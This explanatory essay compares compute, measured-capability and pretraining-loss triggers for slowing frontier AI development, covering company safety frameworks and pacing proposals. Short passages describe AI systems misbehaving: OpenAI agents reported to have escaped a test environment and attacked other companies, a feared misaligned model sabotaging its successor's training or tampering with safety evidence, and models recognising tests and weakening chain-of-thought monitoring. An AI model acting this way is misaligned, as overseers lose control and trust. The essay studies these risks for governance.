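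Compute has an advantage over capability as the basis for a cap because limiting hardware limits how much training anyone can do, whether or not they report it honestly. There is no equivalent for a benchmark score. However, enforcing a hardware limit requires finding the hardware. The MIRI researchers think that sites with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000. They expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, although the limit they propose is 16.

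Inspectors would check that the chips in the declared facilities were running existing models or doing other permitted work. They could, for instance, measure power use and network traffic, or rerun a declared task to see whether the results matched. Any chips whose use they could not verify would have to be switched off.

The agreement would also restrict research. A ceiling on operations does not stop developers from getting more capability out of each operation, so Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also ban the design of more efficient AI chips and research on training methods that could escape the monitoring. Governments would enforce these bans partly by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such restrictions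 are normally a bad idea, but think progress would otherwise make the ceiling useless.

Even the people who argue most strongly for a compute cap do not think it would be enough by itself. A national pacing law that capped training compute but did not restrict research would lack the part of the MIRI plan that is supposed to keep the cap effective.

One of the plan's assumptions has also weakened. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI did not think it obvious that existing models could substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence, so they proposed letting people keep running them. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that AI systems had begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. A cap introduced now would leave those systems in place, so by the MIRI researchers' reasoning, it would probably need controls on their use as well.

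### Do smaller models overtake larger ones?

The best-known critique is Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to fail. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers from the AI developer Cohere, makes much the same case. It draws heavily on Hooker's essay, and she headed Cohere's research arm, Cohere For AI, at the time, so the two are best read as one argument.

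Hooker gives examples of small models that easily beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. Each of the smaller models has 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as the larger one. She also found that the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard rose from 39 percent to 77 percent in about two years. She attributes such gains to better data, better architectures and techniques applied after pretraining, many of which add little or nothing to the operation count.

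These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look because they compare parameter counts rather than compute. Training a small model on far more text can use as much compute as training a large one. Training Aya would take as much compute as training BLOOM if it used 22 times as many tokens. The examples show that parameter count is a poor guide to performance, but not how much better the small models did for the same amount of compute.

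The smaller models were also newer. Heim and Koessler claim that, for a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer cannot cut compute without getting a weaker model. Hooker's examples compare models built with different methods, so they only partly address this claim. Both claims can be true, since more compute may produce a better model in any given year even if this year's small model outperforms last year's large one.

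Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also argues that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, even though smaller models sometimes beat larger ones. This supports looking for new dangers among the largest training runs, but it does not show that 10^25 or 10^26 is the right place to start. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10^26.

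If the threshold is a filter, some dangerous models will escape notice as training methods improve. Regulators can lower the threshold or, as in the EU, designate individual models that fall below it. The problem is worse for a cap, which permits small training runs because they are supposed to be safe and has failed if one of them produces a dangerous model. Regulators then have to either keep lowering the cap, which would affect more and more ordinary computer users, or restrict the research that improves the methods.

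### Other objections, and which rules they affect

Hooker complains that policymakers never explained why they chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Her example is the lower threshold for biological models in President Biden's order. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded it sixfold, without appearing clearly more dangerous than earlier models. Under the order, this mistake led only to an unnecessary report, but a cap at the same level would have prevented researchers from training the model. A threshold used as a filter can therefore start as a rough guess and improve with experience, but one used as a cap needs a much better justification. The MIRI researchers do give reasons for the cap they propose, though they agree that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous.

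A related objection is that the operation count ignores what a developer does to make a model safe. It treats two models trained with the same compute alike, even if only one has had safety training. This hardly matters for a filter, since the next step is to examine both models and find the difference. A cap would stop both, which Scher and colleagues accept because they do not believe anyone can yet make very capable models reliably safe. People who think some developers can do so have a good reason to reject a cap based only on compute.

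Cohere also argues that risk depends on where people use a model. It compares a compute threshold to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, when the same wattage can power a refrigerator or run through a dangling live wire. A modest model that summarises patients' notes might do more harm than a large one that searches historical records. This is a good argument against using compute to regulate every kind of harm. Heim and Koessler agree that most AI rules should not depend on compute, and say that laws on particular uses should deal with problems such as discrimination in hiring. They also complain that Hooker misrepresents what existing compute thresholds are for. The wattage argument has less force against the MIRI cap, which is meant to prevent a model that would be dangerous almost anywhere.

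A more serious problem for both kinds of rule is computation after training. A developer can let a model reason for longer, have it write many answers and keep the best, or give it access to search tools. Hooker points out that these methods can greatly improve performance without adding to training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists the same problem, along with distillation and cheap fine-tuning, as a concern for verifying treaties. A filter based on training compute can miss a model that becomes dangerous through such methods, though later tests might catch it.

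Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold perhaps ten times lower to allow for future improvements after pretraining. In 2024 they did not expect such improvements to let a model catch up with others trained on orders of magnitude more compute. Lowering the threshold that much would mean more paperwork if it is used as a filter, but if it is used as a cap, it would ban runs a tenth the size and still not affect the models people already have. The MIRI draft limits further training of those models, but its list of approved techniques does not cover methods such as prompting that leave a model's parameters unchanged. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the growing use of computation after training could undermine their plan.

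Hooker proposes replacing fixed thresholds with ones that adjust automatically. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 percent of models on an index that combined compute with other measures of risk. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60 percent of the median income and so rises with wages. The proposal has clear advantages as a filter, because regulators would have a predictable workload and would keep examining the models at the frontier. But compute is most useful for stopping a run because it can be known before training, and a developer could not be sure of its model's rank by then. The rule would also fail as a limit on pace, because it would select the same share of models however fast the field was moving.

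## The case for measured capability as the trigger

People worry about large training runs because of what the finished models might be able to do. Supporters of capability thresholds want a rule that applies when a model can do something dangerous, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Such a rule would cover a small model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but not an enormous one that forecasts the weather.

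Tests would also detect improvements made after pretraining, which a compute threshold largely misses, as long as the testers use the same tools and methods as the developer.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that capability tracks risk better than training compute does, and that it is easier to measure than risk itself, estimates of which are still highly unreliable. They therefore recommend using compute as an initial filter and capability as the key trigger for extra safety measures before a high-stakes step, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. This is consistent with Heim and Koessler's defence of compute as a filter.

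### From a harm to a cut-off

A regulator or company sets a capability threshold by working backwards from a harm. In the method Koessler and colleagues describe, it first decides how much risk it will accept. It then builds a risk model, which maps the paths by which an AI system could lead to the harm, and uses the model to set the threshold at the level of ability where the risk would become too high.

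Regulators in other industries already set explicit limits on risk. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a plant's annual risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Some invented numbers illustrate how the steps would work for AI. Suppose a government will accept AI causing at most one extra biological attack per thousand years. Its analysts think that five groups a year would attempt one, that a group with a leading specialist would succeed 2 percent of the time, and that a group without one would always fail. If a model could replace the specialist every time, there would be 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 extra attacks a year, which is a hundred times the limit. So the model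 must be able to replace the specialist at most 1 percent of the time. Testers could give teams that have the model but no specialist the hardest parts of comparable but harmless work, and set the cut-off at one success in a hundred. The cut-off is less precise than it looks because it depends on the analysts' estimates. If ten groups tried each year instead of five, it would have to be half as high.

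Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, takes a similar approach without the numbers. One of its thresholds concerns new biological and chemical weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic considers the main barrier to be expertise that perhaps hundreds of people in the world have. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require recruiting one of those people. The fixed baseline matters because each new model might look only slightly more dangerous than the last.

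The policy does not contain a fixed test or a numerical cut-off for this threshold. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In 2024, it had already stopped relying on tests specified in advance, which it thought could miss new risks or be too cautious, and begun asking for a reasoned argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. This approach is reasonable for a company assessing itself in good faith, but a law that stopped training would need either a more definite test or an official with the authority to make the judgement.

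### Recommendations on intolerable risk

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise companies and governments on setting these thresholds. They recommend leaving a margin of safety for errors in estimating and reducing risk, and testing how capabilities interact as well as testing each one alone. They would compare the model with an appropriate base case to distinguish a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one, as Anthropic does using 2023 as its baseline. They also want many different groups involved in setting the thresholds, and prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds now to waiting for better data.

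Raman and colleagues point out that setting a capability threshold still requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, but makes that decision less visible. In the invented example above, if a company published the cut-off of one success in a hundred but not the accepted risk of one attack per thousand years behind it, nobody else could examine the company's choice about public safety. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make that choice.

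Raman and colleagues define intolerable risk very broadly, with eight categories ranging from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination, toxic content and socioeconomic disruption. They criticise companies for concentrating on catastrophic misuse. Their list makes sense for deciding how people may use AI, but it is less useful for deciding when to slow the training of successor models, since harms such as discrimination depend heavily on where people use a model and can build up even if models gain no new abilities.

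### The companies' thresholds for AI research

The most relevant ability for a pacing rule is AI research, because a model that can do it can speed up work on its own successor. Anthropic set its current threshold for this ability in July 2026, in version 3.4 of its policy, which it still listed as the latest version on 2 December. A model can meet the threshold in two ways.

One trigger is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic would have to "observe or expect" overall AI capabilities improving twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much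 of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling here means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much compute over a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. At double speed, it would grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

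Anthropic added a further condition in July. The threshold would not be met if progress stayed steady only because AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere. The company wants to detect the start of a runaway process, and a steady trend could continue without accelerating. But AI could then be doing most of the research without meeting the condition on acceleration. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

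Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to a programme of work. The company plans to carry out ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, assess its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It recommends that the industry as a whole do much more, including making a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal a model and use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally", because if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

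The policy requires Anthropic to delay development in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then match their safety. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing. The policy therefore leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement in a close race between companies with uneven safety practices, which is roughly when a required delay would be most useful.

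Its commitments used to be firmer. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The main changes since then are as follows:

| Version | Threshold for AI research | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | None, though there was one for models able to copy themselves and adapt autonomously | Pause if safeguards are not ready |
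| October 2024 | Models that can significantly advance AI development | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards |
| March 2025 | Two levels: automating entry-level research work, and dramatically accelerating progress | As in 2024 |
| February 2026 | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | Required delay depends on competitors |
| July 2026 | Replacing all research staff, or doubled progress that is likely to accelerate further | As in February 2026 |

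On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross the threshold for automating entry-level research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it published the rewritten policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold. Anthropic has given reasons for the rewrite, and early guesses about where to set a threshold may well need correcting. Still, a rule does little to limit companies that can raise the threshold as they approach it.

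OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) can stop training, but only at a very advanced stage. It sets two capability levels. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In AI self-improvement, High means a model that helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, shown either by an AI agent that is better than human research scientists or by several months in which a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. At that level, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

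Under the first version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below with safeguards in place. OpenAI's basic approach has therefore changed less than Anthropic's. In May 2026, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of how it managed the most serious risks.

A dispute in July 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell whether a model has reached one of these levels. After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked other companies, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this was not Critical cyber capability, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) also reported a narrower reading, under which a model might have to find a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep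 control of an operating system. OpenAI had rated its newest model as High, like its earlier ones, but after further tests and expert assessments it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities. Applying a threshold whenever a company cannot rule out that a model has reached it is more cautious than waiting for proof, and it makes the developer bear the consequences of poor tests.

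Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, has similar levels. One applies when AI has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. Another applies when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. For these levels, the company extended its safety reviews beyond public releases to large-scale internal use. Such a review can delay the use of a finished model to develop its successor, a delay that SB 53 and the EU Act do not directly require.

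### Anthropic crosses its own threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had met its AI research threshold in a filing for its stock market listing on 10 November 2026. Anthropic said this conclusion was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. These statements can both be true because the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

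The evidence was close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the "early warning threshold". Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

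METR found in its broader assessment that by October, Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. A threshold of exactly double falls well inside that range, so careful people with the same data could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it.

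Anthropic allowed expectations to count, so it did not have to wait for benchmark results that would arrive long after the research that produced them. But outsiders cannot assess the forecast. Zinner notes that the filing does not name the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them or when, and that Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's assessment. On the consequences, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

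### Amodei's speed limit

By then, Anthropic had begun to plan a separate policy on the pace of AI development. In a 19 October roadmap, it suggested that policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to deal with the speed of research, and it aimed to produce a framework by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

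At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. In full recursive self-improvement, models would build their own successors, which would build theirs, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei does not think AI can do this yet, but expects it may be able to soon.

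The speed limit would impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the period substantially. If training ended on 1 March and the period was 90 days, the company's researchers would have to keep using older models for this work until 30 May. Capability triggers the rule, which restricts how the company uses the model but does not forbid training it. Amodei would separately let the government block releases, internal use and frontier training that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

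Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version for each model that "advances the frontier". Amodei also disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment work. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

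Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the waiting period but thinks it is too short. Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, he estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are medians of wide distributions, and he assumes that, from January 2027, the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. A rule that covered only "significantly greater" capabilities would probably achieve less, especially if companies improved their models in small steps.

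The six-week training delay does much worse in Lifland's model, postponing dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The company's other research continues during the delay, so the eventual run can presumably use better methods. If he is roughly right, the start date of a training run matters much less than what researchers are allowed to do in the meantime.

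Lifland's larger objection is that the slowdown needs to last years, longer than the US lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. They also disagree about the trigger. Amodei wants to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, whereas Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. Lifland also thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, but he expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is still weak.

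Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions the strategy behind the proposal. Amodei believes that Anthropic can start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices because employees and customers value them, and that this works best if Anthropic is ahead. Mowshowitz replies that leading also draws other companies into a race to superintelligence, and that Anthropic's own standards are "woefully inadequate". He also complains that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that good choices can make the risks very small. Companies that copy a voluntary threshold also copy its weaknesses. A law would avoid some of the competitive pressure. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that federal rules should generally leave states free to go further.

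### Does the test come too late?

The main objection to a capability threshold is that the test seems to come only after a developer has built the model the rule was supposed to prevent. This objection led Scher and colleagues at MIRI to base their cap on compute.

Whether testing a model before release is early enough depends on the danger. It may be early enough for a model that could help terrorists, because such a model does little harm while it stays unreleased on well-guarded computers. It is much too late for a model that can do AI research, because the developer can put the model to work as soon as training ends. The same is true of another danger that worries Anthropic, which is that a misaligned model inside an AI company could sabotage the training of its successor or tamper with the evidence about whether the successor is safe.

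One reply is to test the current model and use the result to limit the next one. Amodei's waiting period is a simple version of this, since it applies to a model that already exists and delays its use in building a successor. A stricter rule would forbid training a successor that might cross the threshold, which requires estimating how much more capable the successor will be.

Anthropic's original policy tried to keep models from crossing a capability threshold between tests by using a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date, so a run with twice the operations and methods three times as efficient would count as six times larger. A model with a sixfold buffer should stay below the threshold even if its developer scaled it up by nearly that much. If the developer tested again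 after a fourfold increase, the interval in Anthropic's 2024 policy, a 1.5-fold buffer would remain.

Anthropic dropped the specific buffer in 2024 because it could not confidently predict how large one needed to be. It also admitted that its tests in one domain had never been designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. This is a serious problem for a strict limit on successors, but less so for a waiting period, which only requires comparing two existing models.

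Another reply is to set the threshold well below the level of real danger. METR's finding about the July models illustrates this, since models should cross an early warning threshold while catastrophic risk is still low. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards. But a warning only helps if it leads to action, and a lower threshold delays more harmless models. Avoiding those delays was one of the main reasons for choosing capability over compute.

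Developers can also test during training. OpenAI's Critical level already applies to models under development, and Amodei wants companies to assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model. Regular tests of saved copies of the model would let a developer stop partway, having passed the threshold by no more than the progress made between two tests. The developer would still have to protect or delete the unfinished model. The tests would also have to become more frequent as research sped up. If progress is now twice as fast, six months between assessments allows as much change as a year did before.

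## The case for pretraining loss as the trigger

Pretraining loss shares some advantages with both compute and capability. Developers can read it during a training run, well before anyone can test the finished model, and unlike the operation count, it reflects improvements in training methods. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that the leading developers use it to set shared limits. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that a limit based on it would not cover reinforcement learning and could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning.

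### Loss and perplexity

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came. For a text of N tokens, the formula is:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the correct second token, and so on, and ln is the natural logarithm. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. Confident mistakes raise the loss a lot, because a token's contribution grows without limit as the probability the model gave it approaches zero.

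Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale:

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains, so its "log-perplexity" is simply the loss.

Suppose a model predicts four tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −1.39, which add up to −4.16. The loss is the negative of their average, 4.16 / 4 = 1.04, and the perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

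Better prediction also means better compression. An ideal compression program needs one bit to store a token that the model gave a probability of 1/2, and two bits for a token it gave a probability of 1/4. It could store the four tokens in six bits using the first model and in four using the second. This is why Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor.

No model can reach a loss of zero on real text, because some of it is unpredictable. For example, a programmer may have chosen one of several equally sensible variable names. The lowest loss any predictor could achieve is called the entropy of the text, and nobody knows its value for a large body of code or prose.

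### Between compute and capability

Suppose a developer finds a training method that is three times as efficient. If it trains its next model with the same number of operations as its last, the new model will have a lower loss. A compute threshold would treat the two training runs alike, but a loss limit could allow the first and stop the second. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who prefers perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency gains.

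Under a fixed loss limit, better pretraining methods only make the limit cheaper to reach. More companies could then afford to pretrain a model at the limit, but none could lawfully pretrain one with a lower loss.

Loss is also available earlier than a capability score. Kaplan notes that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. They can choose the size of a run so that its final loss should stay above the limit, measure the loss during training, and stop if it falls faster than expected. The partly trained model would still comply with the rule, so the company would not lose everything it had spent.

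Measuring loss needs little elicitation, which means getting a model to show its best performance in a test. The model only has to process text that developers kept out of its training, and a program adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to that text. Benchmarks also become useless once models answer nearly every question correctly. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

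But loss does not measure what a model can do. A regulator who learned that a model's loss had fallen from 0.80 to 0.76 would know that it predicted text better, but not whether it could help someone make a weapon. Someone has to study existing models to work out how loss relates to danger.

### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki began to supply that connection on 22 November 2026 by publishing the losses of OpenAI's pretrained models since GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT. He wrote that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them. OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out sample of its own source code.

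The table gives the approximate values from *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a report on the essay for the Chinese outlet DoNews. The perplexities are correct only if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, which is the usual practice.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Effective step-by-step reasoning, which led to OpenAI's "o" series of reasoning models |
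| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Solving one long-open mathematical problem after another |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | New abilities that nobody can yet name or test for |

The last row is a forecast. Pachocki extrapolates from recent progress and expects "further transformative capabilities" in that window, but he does not know what they will be. Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. In the other rows, lower loss is only part of the reason that the later models can do more, because OpenAI also greatly improved its post-training between GPT-4 and the models below 0.8.

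In the central passage of the proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress in compression. A measure based on perplexity could therefore track general intelligence whether humans or AI systems did the research behind a model. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is harder to apply, partly because it requires judging how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

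Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 window, and to have adversarially tested the safety arguments for these models by the time anyone first uses them. He also proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. They would then set a new limit and milestone.

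His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which search a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects the main current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve, and models to become more aware of when they are being trained or tested. Developers would therefore have to improve their tools before going further, whereas a waiting period like Amodei's would end on a fixed date whether or not the tools had improved.

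Pachocki did not give a value for the first limit. Three of his OpenAI colleagues responded to early criticism by explaining that the essay was not a specific proposal. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project point out that the essay also does not specify who would judge whether a developer had complied.

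Pachocki concedes four weaknesses. Different companies' figures are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to tasks people care about. It also misses gains made outside pretraining, such as long chains of reasoning, which can greatly improve a model's results without lowering its perplexity. Finally, the entropy of the text, which sets the lower limit on perplexity, is unknown, and near that limit a tiny fall in perplexity might accompany a huge gain in intelligence.

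Not knowing the floor makes it harder to choose a series of limits. If the entropy of OpenAI's test code were 0.60, a model at 0.70 would have 0.10 of avoidable loss left, and moving to 0.65 would remove half of it. If the entropy were 0.30, the same step would remove only an eighth. Evenly spaced limits could therefore allow much larger gains in intelligence near the floor. Larsen and colleagues are not very concerned about this, or about the weak connection to practical tasks, because both affect when to slow down, and they think developers should slow down now.

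### Comparing one company with another

Companies measure loss per token, but their tokenizers divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token then contains less text and is easier to predict, which lowers the loss per token.

Suppose two companies test their models on the same passage of 1,000 bytes, where a byte is about one letter of English. The first company's tokenizer divides the passage into 250 tokens, and its model has a loss of 1.00 per token. The second company's tokenizer divides it into 350 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.714 per token. Both models have a total loss of 250, so they predict the passage equally well. But if a rule set the limit at a loss of 0.75 per token, the second model would have crossed it, while the first would seem to be still well above it.

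Dividing by the length of the text in bytes fixes this:

loss per byte = loss per token × number of tokens / number of bytes

Both models have a loss of 0.25 per byte. The conversion is easy for anyone who has the test text and the tokenizer, and OpenAI staff replied to objections like Davidmanheim's by saying the adjustment was not difficult. Davidmanheim thinks companies that sincerely want a common rule should not leave others to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair.

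The same problem can arise within one company. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published chart may not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer divides code into fewer tokens, the loss per token would be higher, and an uncorrected chart would understate how much pretraining improved between the two models.

Loss per byte is still not comparable between companies if each measures it on different text. OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their values, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Repetitive code is easier for any model to predict. A shared test set would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could produce one fairly easily.

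Even when models are tested on the same text, a lower loss may partly reflect differences in their training data. A model trained on more code, for instance, will tend to predict code better without necessarily being better at anything else. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this problem with OpenAI's chart, since the training of recent models has concentrated more on code. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on collections of data from different years. They compared the models on benchmarks because they did not think loss on one fixed dataset would be fair.

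There is some evidence that the choice of text matters less than this suggests. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tested 19 models with public parameters on nine datasets of web text, code and other material. It used only text newer than the models' training data and adjusted for their tokenizers. Models that did well on one of the three kinds of text generally did well on the others, although results on individual datasets agreed less closely. A regulator would therefore be safer using a broad mixture of new text than a sample of one company's code, and would need to replace the text regularly as developers collected newer data.

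### The acceleration of 2026

A limit on loss slows development more if loss would otherwise fall quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models and fits two connected straight lines to the data, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

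A developer would take nearly three years to get from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the recent rate. If that recent rate continues, developers have little time to agree on a limit at the edge of Pachocki's window.

The factor of seven is not very precise. There are only 13 models, so few can fall after the break, and METR gives a range of about four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out text is small. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

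The slow period before the break was also unusual. Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Loss then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. The pseudonymous writer gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research, and used computing capacity that was already available. If so, the rapid fall was largely catching up and need not continue at the same rate. gw does not claim to know this is right, but criticises METR for not presenting it as the default explanation.

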